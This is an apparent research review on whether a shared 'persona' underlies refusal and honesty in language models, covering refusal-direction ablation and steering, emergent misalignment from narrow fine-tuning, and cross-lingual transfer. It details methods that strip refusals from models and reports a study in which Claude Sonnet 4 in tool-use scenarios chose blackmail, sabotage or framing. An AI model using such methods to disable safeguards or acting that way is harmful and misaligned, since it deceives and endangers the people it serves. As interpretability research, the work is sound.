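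An optimizer that searches for large effects can also find routes the network never uses, as Makelov and colleagues showed. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing that specially constructed inputs can suppress one of the independent directions. The model then complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as many as when they ablated the direction. So inputs can affect this direction, although ordinary requests may not. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which may have limited how much the directions could differ.

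Refusal, then, probably has more than one mechanism of its own. But representationally independent directions can still have a common cause. Two lamps on the same circuit are independent in this sense, because unscrewing one bulb leaves the other lit, but a power cut darkens both. If a refusal direction and an honesty direction passed the test, neither would depend on the other, but both could still depend on a persona. To find out, researchers would also have to change the persona representation and see whether both directions weaken.

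### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model presumably has to recognize that a request is dangerous before refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether recognition and refusal are the same internal signal. They compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that chat software adds.

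The model's mistakes were the useful cases: it accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. Accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful ones at the second. So the first position mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second mainly reflects whether the model will refuse it.

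Zhao and colleagues tested the causal effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Because "No" is also a typical refusal word, the two directions should push the model toward different answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

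Later work has mostly confirmed the separation, though not its details. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed only 33% of such judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. What refusal depends on also seems to vary by model. Of the four models compared, refusal appeared to depend on harm in two and on moral content more broadly in one, while the fourth was unclear.

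The evidence conflicts about where in the network the harm and refusal signals separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found them nearly perpendicular at every layer of a multilingual model, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The harm signal was clearest at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. But *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and separate most in the late ones. The two papers construct the directions differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

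A model can also recognize a harmful request when it fails to refuse it. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used that signal as a detector. On harmful requests disguised with persuasion, it was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content.

This separates recognizing harm from acting on it, which is consistent with both explanations. Even a conscientious character has to notice a danger before declining to help. A model that recognizes the danger and helps anyway might be playing an indifferent character, or it might have a broken refusal mechanism. Researchers could learn more by testing the model's honesty and advice under the same conditions.

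### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. The cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

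Steering hid these differences. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. At the reported steering strengths, most refusal rates were above 90%, so differences between directions would have been hard to detect.

Ablation was more informative. Removing a direction extracted from safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the time in the categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. In a pooled test, however, removing the same direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

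A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much larger effect in the pooled test. In Gemma 2 9B, it reversed 81.1% of refusals, while no single category's direction reversed more than 14.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core. The toy model suggests that a mixed direction could also work by combining separate mechanisms, if one request activates more than one of them. Joad and colleagues have better evidence for a common core from their sparse autoencoder, in which some features were active across many categories and others were specific to one or a few.

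### Refusal and honesty

Changing one safe behavior without changing another would test the persona claim more directly. The closest evidence is a side effect that Wollschläger and colleagues measured when they ablated refusal directions in seven models. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. Ablating the usual direction lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, with an average of 5.6. They also optimized a direction to leave harmless requests unaffected, and ablating that one lowered scores by only 3.1 points on average.

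So some of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness came from the way researchers extracted the usual direction. The remaining drop in truthfulness could come from a shared cause, or from a general loss of caution that makes the model more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. TruthfulQA also covers only part of honesty, since a model can get facts right and still misdescribe its own behavior.

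These results suggest that refusal and truthfulness partly dissociate in one direction. Showing the other direction would require an edit that makes a model dishonest while it still refuses harmful requests. Without that evidence, it remains possible that refusal is more sensitive than truthfulness to a loss of the same persona, just as the complex maze was more sensitive to brain damage.

### Why narrow training spreads

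Researchers can also use fine-tuning to try to teach a model one kind of bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, while leaving everything else alone. Emergent misalignment shows that this often fails. Soligo and colleagues returned to the problem in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), they explain that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable.

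To keep the misalignment from spreading, Soligo and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior. Kaczér and colleagues write a penalty of this kind as:

loss = error on the training data + λ · D_KL(new model, original model)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. The penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

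Changing the pace of training doesn't seem to produce a narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under 29 learning schedules. No schedule left the model meaningfully better aligned elsewhere without fitting the training data less well. But they tested only one model and one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to much the same solution.

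In Kaczér and colleagues' own comparison, the penalty prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. Mixing in carefully selected examples of good behavior gave the best balance between preventing broad misalignment and letting the model learn the narrow behavior. However, a model that looks narrowly misaligned may still be broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The training had apparently caused broad misalignment that appeared when a prompt resembled the poisoned examples.

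The persona view explains all this fairly well. If the network can already represent a malicious character, switching to that character everywhere is one simple change, while switching only for medical questions also requires a rule about when to switch. But any mechanism that affects many kinds of answers would make the broad change simpler than the narrow one, even a mechanism that doesn't encode a character, such as a general tendency to give worse answers.

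Training away refusals gives mixed evidence as well. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues removed refusals in specific domains and found that broader misalignment could follow, as we would expect if refusals and other safe behaviors had a common cause. However, OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o never had refusal training and showed no general misalignment. A persona theorist could say that unlearning refusals teaches a model something bad about its character, and that the helpful-only model had no refusals to unlearn. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results.

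### Why the location of the edit matters

Changing one safe behavior without affecting the others often doesn't rule out a shared persona, because the pathways from the persona to each behavior can split in later layers. For example, the model might combine its persona representation with a representation of danger, select refusal, and then generate the wording. Disabling the last step would stop refusals but leave honesty intact, even if both depend on the persona. A selective effect therefore counts against the persona view only if the edit acts at or before the proposed persona representation. Fine-tuning that changes only the late layers raises the same issue.

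An experimenter can check the location in three steps:

1. Restore or replace the persona representation at one layer after another, and note where this changes all the safe behaviors. If it changes them at layer 12 but not at layer 20, later stages have probably already used the information by layer 20.
2. Make the selective edit at layer 12 or earlier, and record whether the persona representation changes afterward.
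3. Repeat the edit while holding the persona representation at its original value.

If the edit changes the persona representation and nearly eliminates refusals but leaves honesty intact, that would be evidence against a shared persona, especially if another edit reduced honesty and left refusals intact. If refusals stop while the persona representation stays the same, the edit bypassed the persona. Refusal would then have at least one other cause, but the persona could still contribute. The third step shows how much of the effect went through the persona, because fixing the persona representation's value should remove that part.

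An edit's location includes the token as well as the layer. Zhao and colleagues found representations of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens, so an edit at the end of the prompt might come too late to affect information the model used earlier.

Zhong and Li added the compliant persona direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, then tried removing it at layer 20 and at other layers. The refusal rate was 85.9% with removal at layer 22 and 49.8% at layer 24, but only 1.9% at layer 18. Removal at layer 18 couldn't have worked, because the direction wasn't added until layer 20. They conclude that the persona controls refusal in a band of late layers, but the start of that band reflects where they added the direction and is weak evidence of where the persona normally acts.

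The decline after layer 20 is more informative because it suggests that later layers were already using the added direction. Zhong and Li also added a refusal direction to the steered model. Refusals stayed at 2.6% when they added it at layer 14, before the persona direction, but rose to 42.8% when they added it at layer 22. Refusal therefore seems to have a later stage that researchers can change after the persona direction has taken effect, which matches the assumption in the persona view's reply.

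### When no selective edit turns up

Failing to find an edit that changes only one safe behavior is only weak evidence that the behaviors share a cause. Research on refusal shows how a search can miss separate mechanisms. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal so effectively that refusal appeared to have one mechanism. Finding the others required an optimizer with an explicit independence requirement. If Joad and colleagues had only steered the model, they would have seen 11 kinds of refusal behave almost identically.

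Most searches cover only linear directions at a few layers and a few tokens, in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they could miss a selective mechanism that lies elsewhere or has a curved representation. A backup mechanism could also hide the effect of removing the selective one. With small samples, a five-point drop in honesty caused by noise could make a selective edit look as if it changed honesty too.

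A more powerful search can produce the opposite error. Optimizing a change to reduce refusals and preserve honesty may yield one that only suppresses refusal phrases in a late layer, after the proposed mediator. Researchers should therefore limit the search to layers at or before the mediator and test the result on new prompts.

A failed search would be stronger evidence of a shared cause if the same method had worked in a case where researchers knew a separate mechanism existed. They could create such a case by training a separate refusal mechanism into a copy of the model, such as one that blocks a single harmless topic, and checking whether the search finds it. If the method reliably found such mechanisms, even weak ones, but found no way to separate the model's ordinary refusals from its honesty, a shared cause would be considerably more likely.

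## Transfer across languages

A conscientious assistant should be as conscientious in Swahili as in English, because character doesn't depend on language. If one persona representation drives safe behavior, persona directions extracted in different languages should match. The default assistant should also have about the same position along the direction in each language, and steering with it should have about the same effect.

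### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

Daniel Yoo, Naama Rozen and Evan Harris made all three comparisons in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They took 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions that Lu and colleagues used, had GPT-5.6 Sol translate them into 30 languages, and extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in each language and in English.

Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two independent extractions of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. Languages with more text online tended to have axes closer to the English one, with a correlation of 0.774 between cosine similarity and a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Yoo and colleagues found the same trend when they used Runjin Chen's method to extract persona vectors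 for the assistant, though those vectors were more alike across languages.

| Share of web pages | Axis: cosine with English | Persona vector: cosine with English | Answers in full role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82.4% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | 0.577 | 0.713 | 37.9% |

Chinese is an exception to this pattern, because it has one of the largest shares of web pages but its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis. Its average cosine with the other 29 axes was 0.509, while those 29 averaged 0.785 with each other. Qwen models, which come from a Chinese lab, decline to answer or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese, so Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant has a rule-following component that the English one lacks. If so, the model has learned two somewhat different characters, and their directions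 should differ. This is plausible, but here too the persona account can explain different directions as easily as similar ones.

The default assistant's position also varied by language. Lu and colleagues had set their capping threshold from English activations, and the default assistant was above it only in English. It tended to be farther below the threshold in languages with less text. Taken at face value, this means the assistant in those languages is already partway to playing another character.

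But a change of language might shift every state along the axis. If the assistant is at 8 and the villain at 6 in English, but they are at 5 and 3 in Swahili, a threshold of 7 separates them only in English, even though the gap is 2 in both languages. Yoo and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring the distance between the default state and fully harmful answers. It averaged 8.0% of the typical activation length in the languages with the most text and 5.7% in those with the least. However, that comparison covers only eight languages, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

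### How much of the difference is real

Random noise in the extraction explains little of the mismatch. Two Swahili extractions agreed at 0.886. If the noise in each extraction is independent, we can estimate the noise-free cosine by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two agreement figures:

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Translation errors are harder to dismiss, because no native speaker checked the translations, and repeating the extraction with the same translations would reproduce any errors. However, the default assistant's activations, which require only the translated questions, also became less similar to those in English as a language's share of the web fell, so mistranslated role prompts can't be the whole explanation.

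The model also played roles less fully in languages with less text, and only answers with full role-play counted toward the axis. When Yoo and colleagues averaged all the answers instead, the correlation with web share stayed at 0.774. This corrects for the unequal number of answers across languages but not for weaker role-play. If the model only partly plays a soldier in Swahili, the vector from those answers only partly reflects the role.

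Tokenization probably accounts for part of the difference. The model splits text in rarer languages into more pieces, and languages with more tokens per character had less similar axes (a correlation of −0.875). When Yoo and colleagues included both web share and tokenization in a regression, each still predicted the cosine similarity.

The cosines between languages should also be compared with cosines between methods within one language. In English, the persona vector for the assistant had a cosine of 0.831 with the published axis, about the same as the average cosine between English and the other high-resource languages. For single traits, cosines within a language can be lower. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narration, and in Apertus-8B the three kinds had cosines below 0.5 with each other. Each kind still had some steering effect on prompts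 written for the other two. Even Swahili's cosine of 0.378 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a different character in that language.

The axes also seem to have similar meanings. Yoo and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens to find the word that best matched each axis, and in 26 of the 31 languages that word was "recommendations" or "policies".

### Steering with the English axis

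Whether the English axis works in other languages matters more than whether it resembles their own axes. Yoo and colleagues gave the model 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, along with a prompt that cast it as an amoral character. They steered the model along either the English axis or the language's own.

Steering away from the Assistant along the language's own axis produced clearly harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis, averaged over several strengths. Steering toward the Assistant along the language's own axis reduced harm slightly more at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one, where it was 1.8 points.

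These gaps are small compared with the overall effect of steering toward the Assistant, which cut harmful help by 28 points at the highest reported strength. They are larger relative to the effect of steering away, which raised harmful help by only 6.6 points, from 51.1% to 57.7%. The English axis may have lost around a third of that effect.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A push of length α along the English axis moves the state only α·cos θ along the other language's axis, where θ is the angle between them. The nine languages include three from each row of the table, so their cosines probably average about 0.7. If a language's own axis were the only direction that mattered, steering along the English axis should have had about 70% of the effect of steering along that language's own axis. The results for steering away from the Assistant fit that estimate. The English axis did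 better when steering toward the Assistant, perhaps because strong steering along either axis was already close to its maximum effect.

According to the paper's abstract, the model has no single assistant representation across languages, but according to its discussion, the representation is "partly shared". The steering results support the second description. However, they cover only harmful help under one kind of role-play, so they don't show whether steering along the English axis would also affect honesty in Korean or Bengali.

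### Refusal directions

Refusal directions seem to transfer better than the Assistant Axis, at least between languages in which the model already refuses reliably. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Xinpeng Wang, Mingyang Wang et al., 2025) compared 14 languages and found that their refusal directions were nearly parallel. Ablating the English direction removed most refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B stopped it from complying with harmful requests in most languages.

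Yoruba was the exception. The models tested for baseline safety complied with 57% to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests before any edit, and adding the English direction to Gemma only halved the rate. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues attribute weaker safety outside English to poor separation between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Poor separation can't be the full explanation, because in Llama 3.1 8B the separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

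Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ablating a refusal direction in Tajik can therefore add at most eight points, so Ivanova divided each change by the room that was left:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

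On this measure, the English direction transferred well to the other three languages, and the Belarusian direction transferred well to all but Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language, but this understates the Tajik direction's effect. Ablating it raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 5% to 33% in English.

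The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, it was nearly perpendicular to the English direction, but the similarity between the two directions peaked at layers 35 to 40. Measuring cosine similarity at a single layer can therefore make related directions look unrelated.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report much weaker sharing in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the usual harmful-minus-safe difference in English (r_en) and in each other language (r_ℓ), then calculated how much of the English difference the other language retained:

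retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

This share equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths, so a weak signal lowers it even when the direction is right. It was under 10% in 11 of the 12 pairings of language and model, and 27% for Swahili in Llama.

Oppong and colleagues measured these signals without changing them, so their results don't show that steering would fail. According to Yoo and colleagues, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that refusal directions from English can increase refusals of harmful requests in other languages. The models in the African-language study often produced repetitive or corrupted text, so some of the missing signal may reflect poor comprehension. But Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it seems to have understood that request and failed to refuse it.

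Refusal and persona may behave differently in Chinese. The Chinese refusal direction transferred as well as the German and Thai ones in Qwen2.5-7B, but the Chinese Assistant Axis was the outlier in Qwen3-32B. If refusals depended closely on the persona, an unusual Chinese persona should have made the Chinese refusal direction unusual too. However, these results come from two different models, and refusal might use a final stage shared across languages even where the personas differ. A follow-up could extract both directions from one model, which would take little compute.

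### Bad characters

Undesirable traits also transfer unevenly. Yoo and colleagues cite Kim and Kang (2026), who found that "evil" persona vectors transfer better from high-resource languages to low-resource ones than the reverse. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. The asymmetry may come from noise, since a vector extracted from poor role-play in a low-resource language should work badly in any language.

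Fine-tuning results are similar. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes training small multilingual models on harmful English data and testing them in eight languages. Misalignment appeared in all eight, but was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with a shared misalignment direction. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that weight changes learned from English dialogue also shifted the personality of Korean and Chinese models in the intended direction. Both results make it unlikely that the training affected only particular English words.

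### Why separate mechanisms would transfer too

Multilingual models represent many concepts in a form partly shared across languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a way to test this. Researchers average the model's activations for "mill" while it translates the word between several pairs of languages. They then insert that average while the model translates "skirt" between two other languages, with French as the output. If the model writes the French word for "mill", its representation of the concept isn't tied to the languages used to compute the average.

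The sharing does not depend on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a shared space in a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, although the circuits for words such as "the" remained largely specific to each language. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found partly shared machinery for subject-verb agreement across 29 languages, so languages can share machinery that has nothing to do with character.

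This weakens successful transfer as evidence for a persona. Suppose that for a given request in any language, the early layers produce the toy model's state a + b, the sum of its unrelated refusal and honesty directions. The "persona" direction is then the same in English and Spanish, the default assistant sits at the same position in both, and steering changes both behaviors equally. The transfer test therefore succeeds even though refusal and honesty have separate mechanisms.

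Successful transfer helps rule out explanations based on English wording, such as a direction that only promotes "I'm sorry". It can't rule out a shared concept of danger or a cautious tone, since both can exist in any language.

A useful control would measure how well directions unrelated to personas transfer across languages. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), sentiment directions from individual languages had cosines of about 0.94 to 0.99 with a direction computed from several languages together. Those figures are probably inflated, because the combined direction presumably includes each language's own examples. Even so, persona directions are clearly not the only ones that agree closely across languages.

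### Why failed transfer is ambiguous

A direction can also fail to transfer because the model handles the target language badly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, notes that models are both less safe and worse at following instructions in languages with fewer resources. A model that only partly understands a request may fail to recognize that it is dangerous, regardless of the persona the model has adopted.

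Including languages in which a classifier fails even on its own language can distort a transfer result. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained classifiers to recognize grammatical sentences from a model's activations in 17 languages, then tested each classifier on the other languages. Transfer fell as the languages became less alike (r = −0.66). But in four of the languages, the classifiers did no better than chance even on their own language. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47, and the share of variation in transfer explained by language distance fell from 44% to 22%.

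Steering can also do more damage in some languages than in others. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), moderate steering caused no switching to another script for prompts in English, German or Spanish, but for prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic, 61% of the generated tokens were in a different script. Honesty or refusal scores for such text would mostly reflect the damage. Researchers should therefore match steering across languages by its effect on coherence as well as by its strength.

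### Comparing several behaviors language by language

Models are less safe in some languages than in others, so researchers can ask whether refusal, honesty and harmless advice weaken in the *same* languages. General competence has to be taken into account first, because poor comprehension would lower all three. For behavior b in language ℓ, a simple model is:

safety score(b, ℓ) = intercept(b) + slope(b) × competence(ℓ) + remainder(b, ℓ)

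Competence in each language should be measured on tasks unrelated to safety, such as reading comprehension and following harmless instructions. The remainder is how much safer or less safe the model is than its competence in that language predicts.

In an invented example, refusal usually falls by 10 points and honesty by 5 for every 10-point fall in competence. The model is 20 points less competent in some language than in English, so it should lose 20 points of refusal and 10 of honesty. If it loses 45 and 30, both behaviors are much weaker than expected, as we would expect if the persona were damaged. If it loses 45 and 10, only refusal has an unexplained loss, which suggests a separate mechanism.

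Existing results offer weak evidence for the second pattern. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models in English, Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish and found that truthfulness differed less between languages than expected. In other work, refusals nearly disappeared in Tajik and Bashkir. These studies used different models and languages, so the contrast only justifies comparing truthfulness and refusals in the same models and languages.

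Thirty languages would give only a rough answer. A correlation of 0.5 between the remainders for refusal and honesty would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73, and related languages aren't independent data points. Developers may also have done more safety training of every kind in some languages, which would make refusal and honesty strong or weak together even if they relied on separate mechanisms.

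Steering can help with that last problem. In a language where all three behaviors are weaker than competence predicts, researchers could steer the model toward the Assistant along that language's own axis, at a strength that keeps the text coherent, and steer along random directions as a control. Refusal, honesty and harmless advice should all recover if the weakness comes from the persona. If only refusal recovers, the axis probably contains something specific to refusal, and the other two behaviors are weak for a different reason.

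## Transfer across tasks and formats

A consistent character should carry over to new kinds of task as well as to new languages. An assistant that admits its mistakes in conversation should also admit them when it writes code, fills in a database record or operates software for a user. Researchers test this by changing a trait in one kind of task, usually by fine-tuning on narrow examples, and then measuring it in tasks that the training left out. Emergent misalignment was surprising because traits spread this way at all, and later studies have tried to measure how far they spread.

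### A line that predicts the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained two personas into five open models. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice, such as telling a novice skateboarder to skip protective gear. They trained it on either medical advice or extreme sports, then tested it on the other topic and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice. They trained the sycophantic persona, which agrees with whatever the user believes, on legal or medical questions and also tested it on finance, security and sports. A judge model measured the share of answers that showed the persona.

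For each pair of topics, most training runs fell close to one line, even though the models came from different families:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of the trait in the training topic, p_out is its rate in another topic, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a share back into z, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to change.

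For medical advice and DIY, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. Take a slope of 0.6 and an invented intercept of −0.4, and suppose a new model gives unsafe medical advice 80% of the time:

Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 0.84

−0.4 + 0.6 × 0.84 ≈ 0.10

Φ(0.10) ≈ 0.54

The line predicts a 54% rate of unsafe DIY advice. If gentler training had left the medical rate at 50%, it would predict 34%.

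In 14 pairs of topics, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the converted rates. This is probably due in part to the learning rates, which spanned six orders of magnitude, so some models barely learned the trait and others showed it almost every time. Over that range, nearly any two rates that rise with training will correlate strongly. Models left out of the fit were harder to predict, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both, so the 54% above could easily be 44% or 64%. In 7 of 50 such tests of unsafe advice, the line did worse than the left-out model's own average would have.

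Low-rank updates and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by reducing how much the model learned.

### Why separate mechanisms would also give a line

A stable line looks like the mark of a single cause, but it is also what we should expect if the same updates train several mechanisms at once. Suppose medical advice and DIY advice have unconnected mechanisms, and let t be the amount of training. Each update weakens the safe mechanism for both topics, but more slowly for DIY:

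Φ⁻¹(p_in) = −2 + t

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = −1.6 + 0.6t

Substituting t = Φ⁻¹(p_in) + 2 into the second equation gives Φ⁻¹(p_out) = −0.4 + 0.6 Φ⁻¹(p_in), which is the line in the worked example. The equations would be the same if t were the strength of one bad persona that drove both kinds of advice. Changing the learning rate or the length of training changes t, so it moves a model along the line whether or not one persona drives both kinds of advice.

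Similar linear relationships also appear where character has no obvious role. Miller and colleagues (2021), whose method Mukherjee and colleagues used, found that a classifier's accuracy on familiar data linearly predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data.

The experiment is also narrower than the claim about safe behavior, because giving unsafe DIY advice and giving unsafe medical advice are the same behavior on different topics. Testing for a persona behind several safe behaviors would have required training on medical advice and then scoring refusal and honesty separately.

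### Training only the last layers

The slope did depend on which layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For medical advice and DIY, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the shallower slope in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice topics.

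A shallower slope doesn't always mean less spread. If both lines had the invented intercept of −0.4, they would cross where the medical rate is 50%. Training the last layers would then lower the rate of unsafe DIY advice from 74% to 58% at a medical rate of 95%, but raise it from 18% to 24% at a medical rate of 20%. The researchers therefore also matched runs that had nearly the same rate in the training topic. Across all matched comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate in other topics by a median of only 2 points. Where both models showed the trait at least half the time in training topics, the median reduction was 28 points.

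Two models can give equally unsafe medical advice but very different DIY advice. This couldn't happen if both kinds of advice depended only on one internal state, so training the last layers must produce some of the unsafe medical advice in some other way. As with other late edits, this is only weak evidence against a persona, because the last layers probably come after the point where the model uses its persona representation.

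Sycophancy complicates this explanation. Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, it appeared at nearly the same rate inside and outside the training topic. If training the last layers bypasses the persona, sycophancy should have spread less too. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily. The format of the questions may be part of the reason. In their legal and medical examples, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief, so a model could learn to agree whenever it sees that pattern, whatever the topic.

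They also trained one model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. The slope again fell as the trained layers got deeper. Reading comprehension isn't a character trait, so depth may matter only because early layers perform computations that more tasks share.

Steering did not reproduce the pattern seen with fine-tuning. The researchers extracted a direction for unsafe medical advice at each layer of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and added it at the same layer of the original model. Steering in the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. But steering in the early and late layers often had little effect on either topic, so the slopes there are mostly noise. The result gives a reason not to infer where a persona is represented from where fine-tuning spreads most, but it supports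 little else.

### Safe training that spreads

Most transfer studies make a model behave worse, so they don't show whether good behavior spreads as bad behavior does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which good behavior did spread. The study, done at Anthropic, used models such as Claude Sonnet 4. When a fictional scenario gave that model a goal, software tools and an unethical shortcut, it took the shortcut in 22% of tests on average, choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

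Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also explained the values behind its choices, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

Training on about 3 million tokens of ordinary conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant had no tools and faced no temptation itself. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit of misbehavior, where training on scenarios close to the test had not helped.

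A persona account predicts this kind of transfer, from what a model recommends to what it does. But the dilemmas often involved the same temptation as the tests, which was to break norms or evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal. The model may have learned a way of reasoning about that temptation that it could apply to both a user's choice and its own, without any change to a general character.

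In one experiment, training on documents with no assistant dialogue also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The documents were texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have) and stories, not about blackmail, in which AIs behaved well.

The original failure is also evidence that safe behavior in one format does not always carry over to another. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of chat without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it was enough for chat but not for tool use. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pre-training had taught it about fictional AIs. In support, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, although the rate was still high. On this reading, the persona affects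 behavior, but a change of format can stop it from doing so.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, ran a more controlled experiment on a small model, Mistral 7B. They first trained it only to be helpful, and it then gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. Next they fine-tuned copies on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. Each copy's safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Even for the least successful copy, the rate of harmful answers on a general safety test fell by about 56 percentage points. The copies also improved on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

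The general test only counts harmful answers to harmful requests, so a single refusal mechanism that spreads to new topics would explain the improvement. The more distinctive part of the study tested which character the model acquired. Another model had rewritten the safety answers to follow one of four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue, or subordination to humans. The researchers then asked every copy whether it agreed with statements drawn from 360 test items about ethics. If training had only activated a generic good-assistant persona, the four constitutions should have produced similar opinions.

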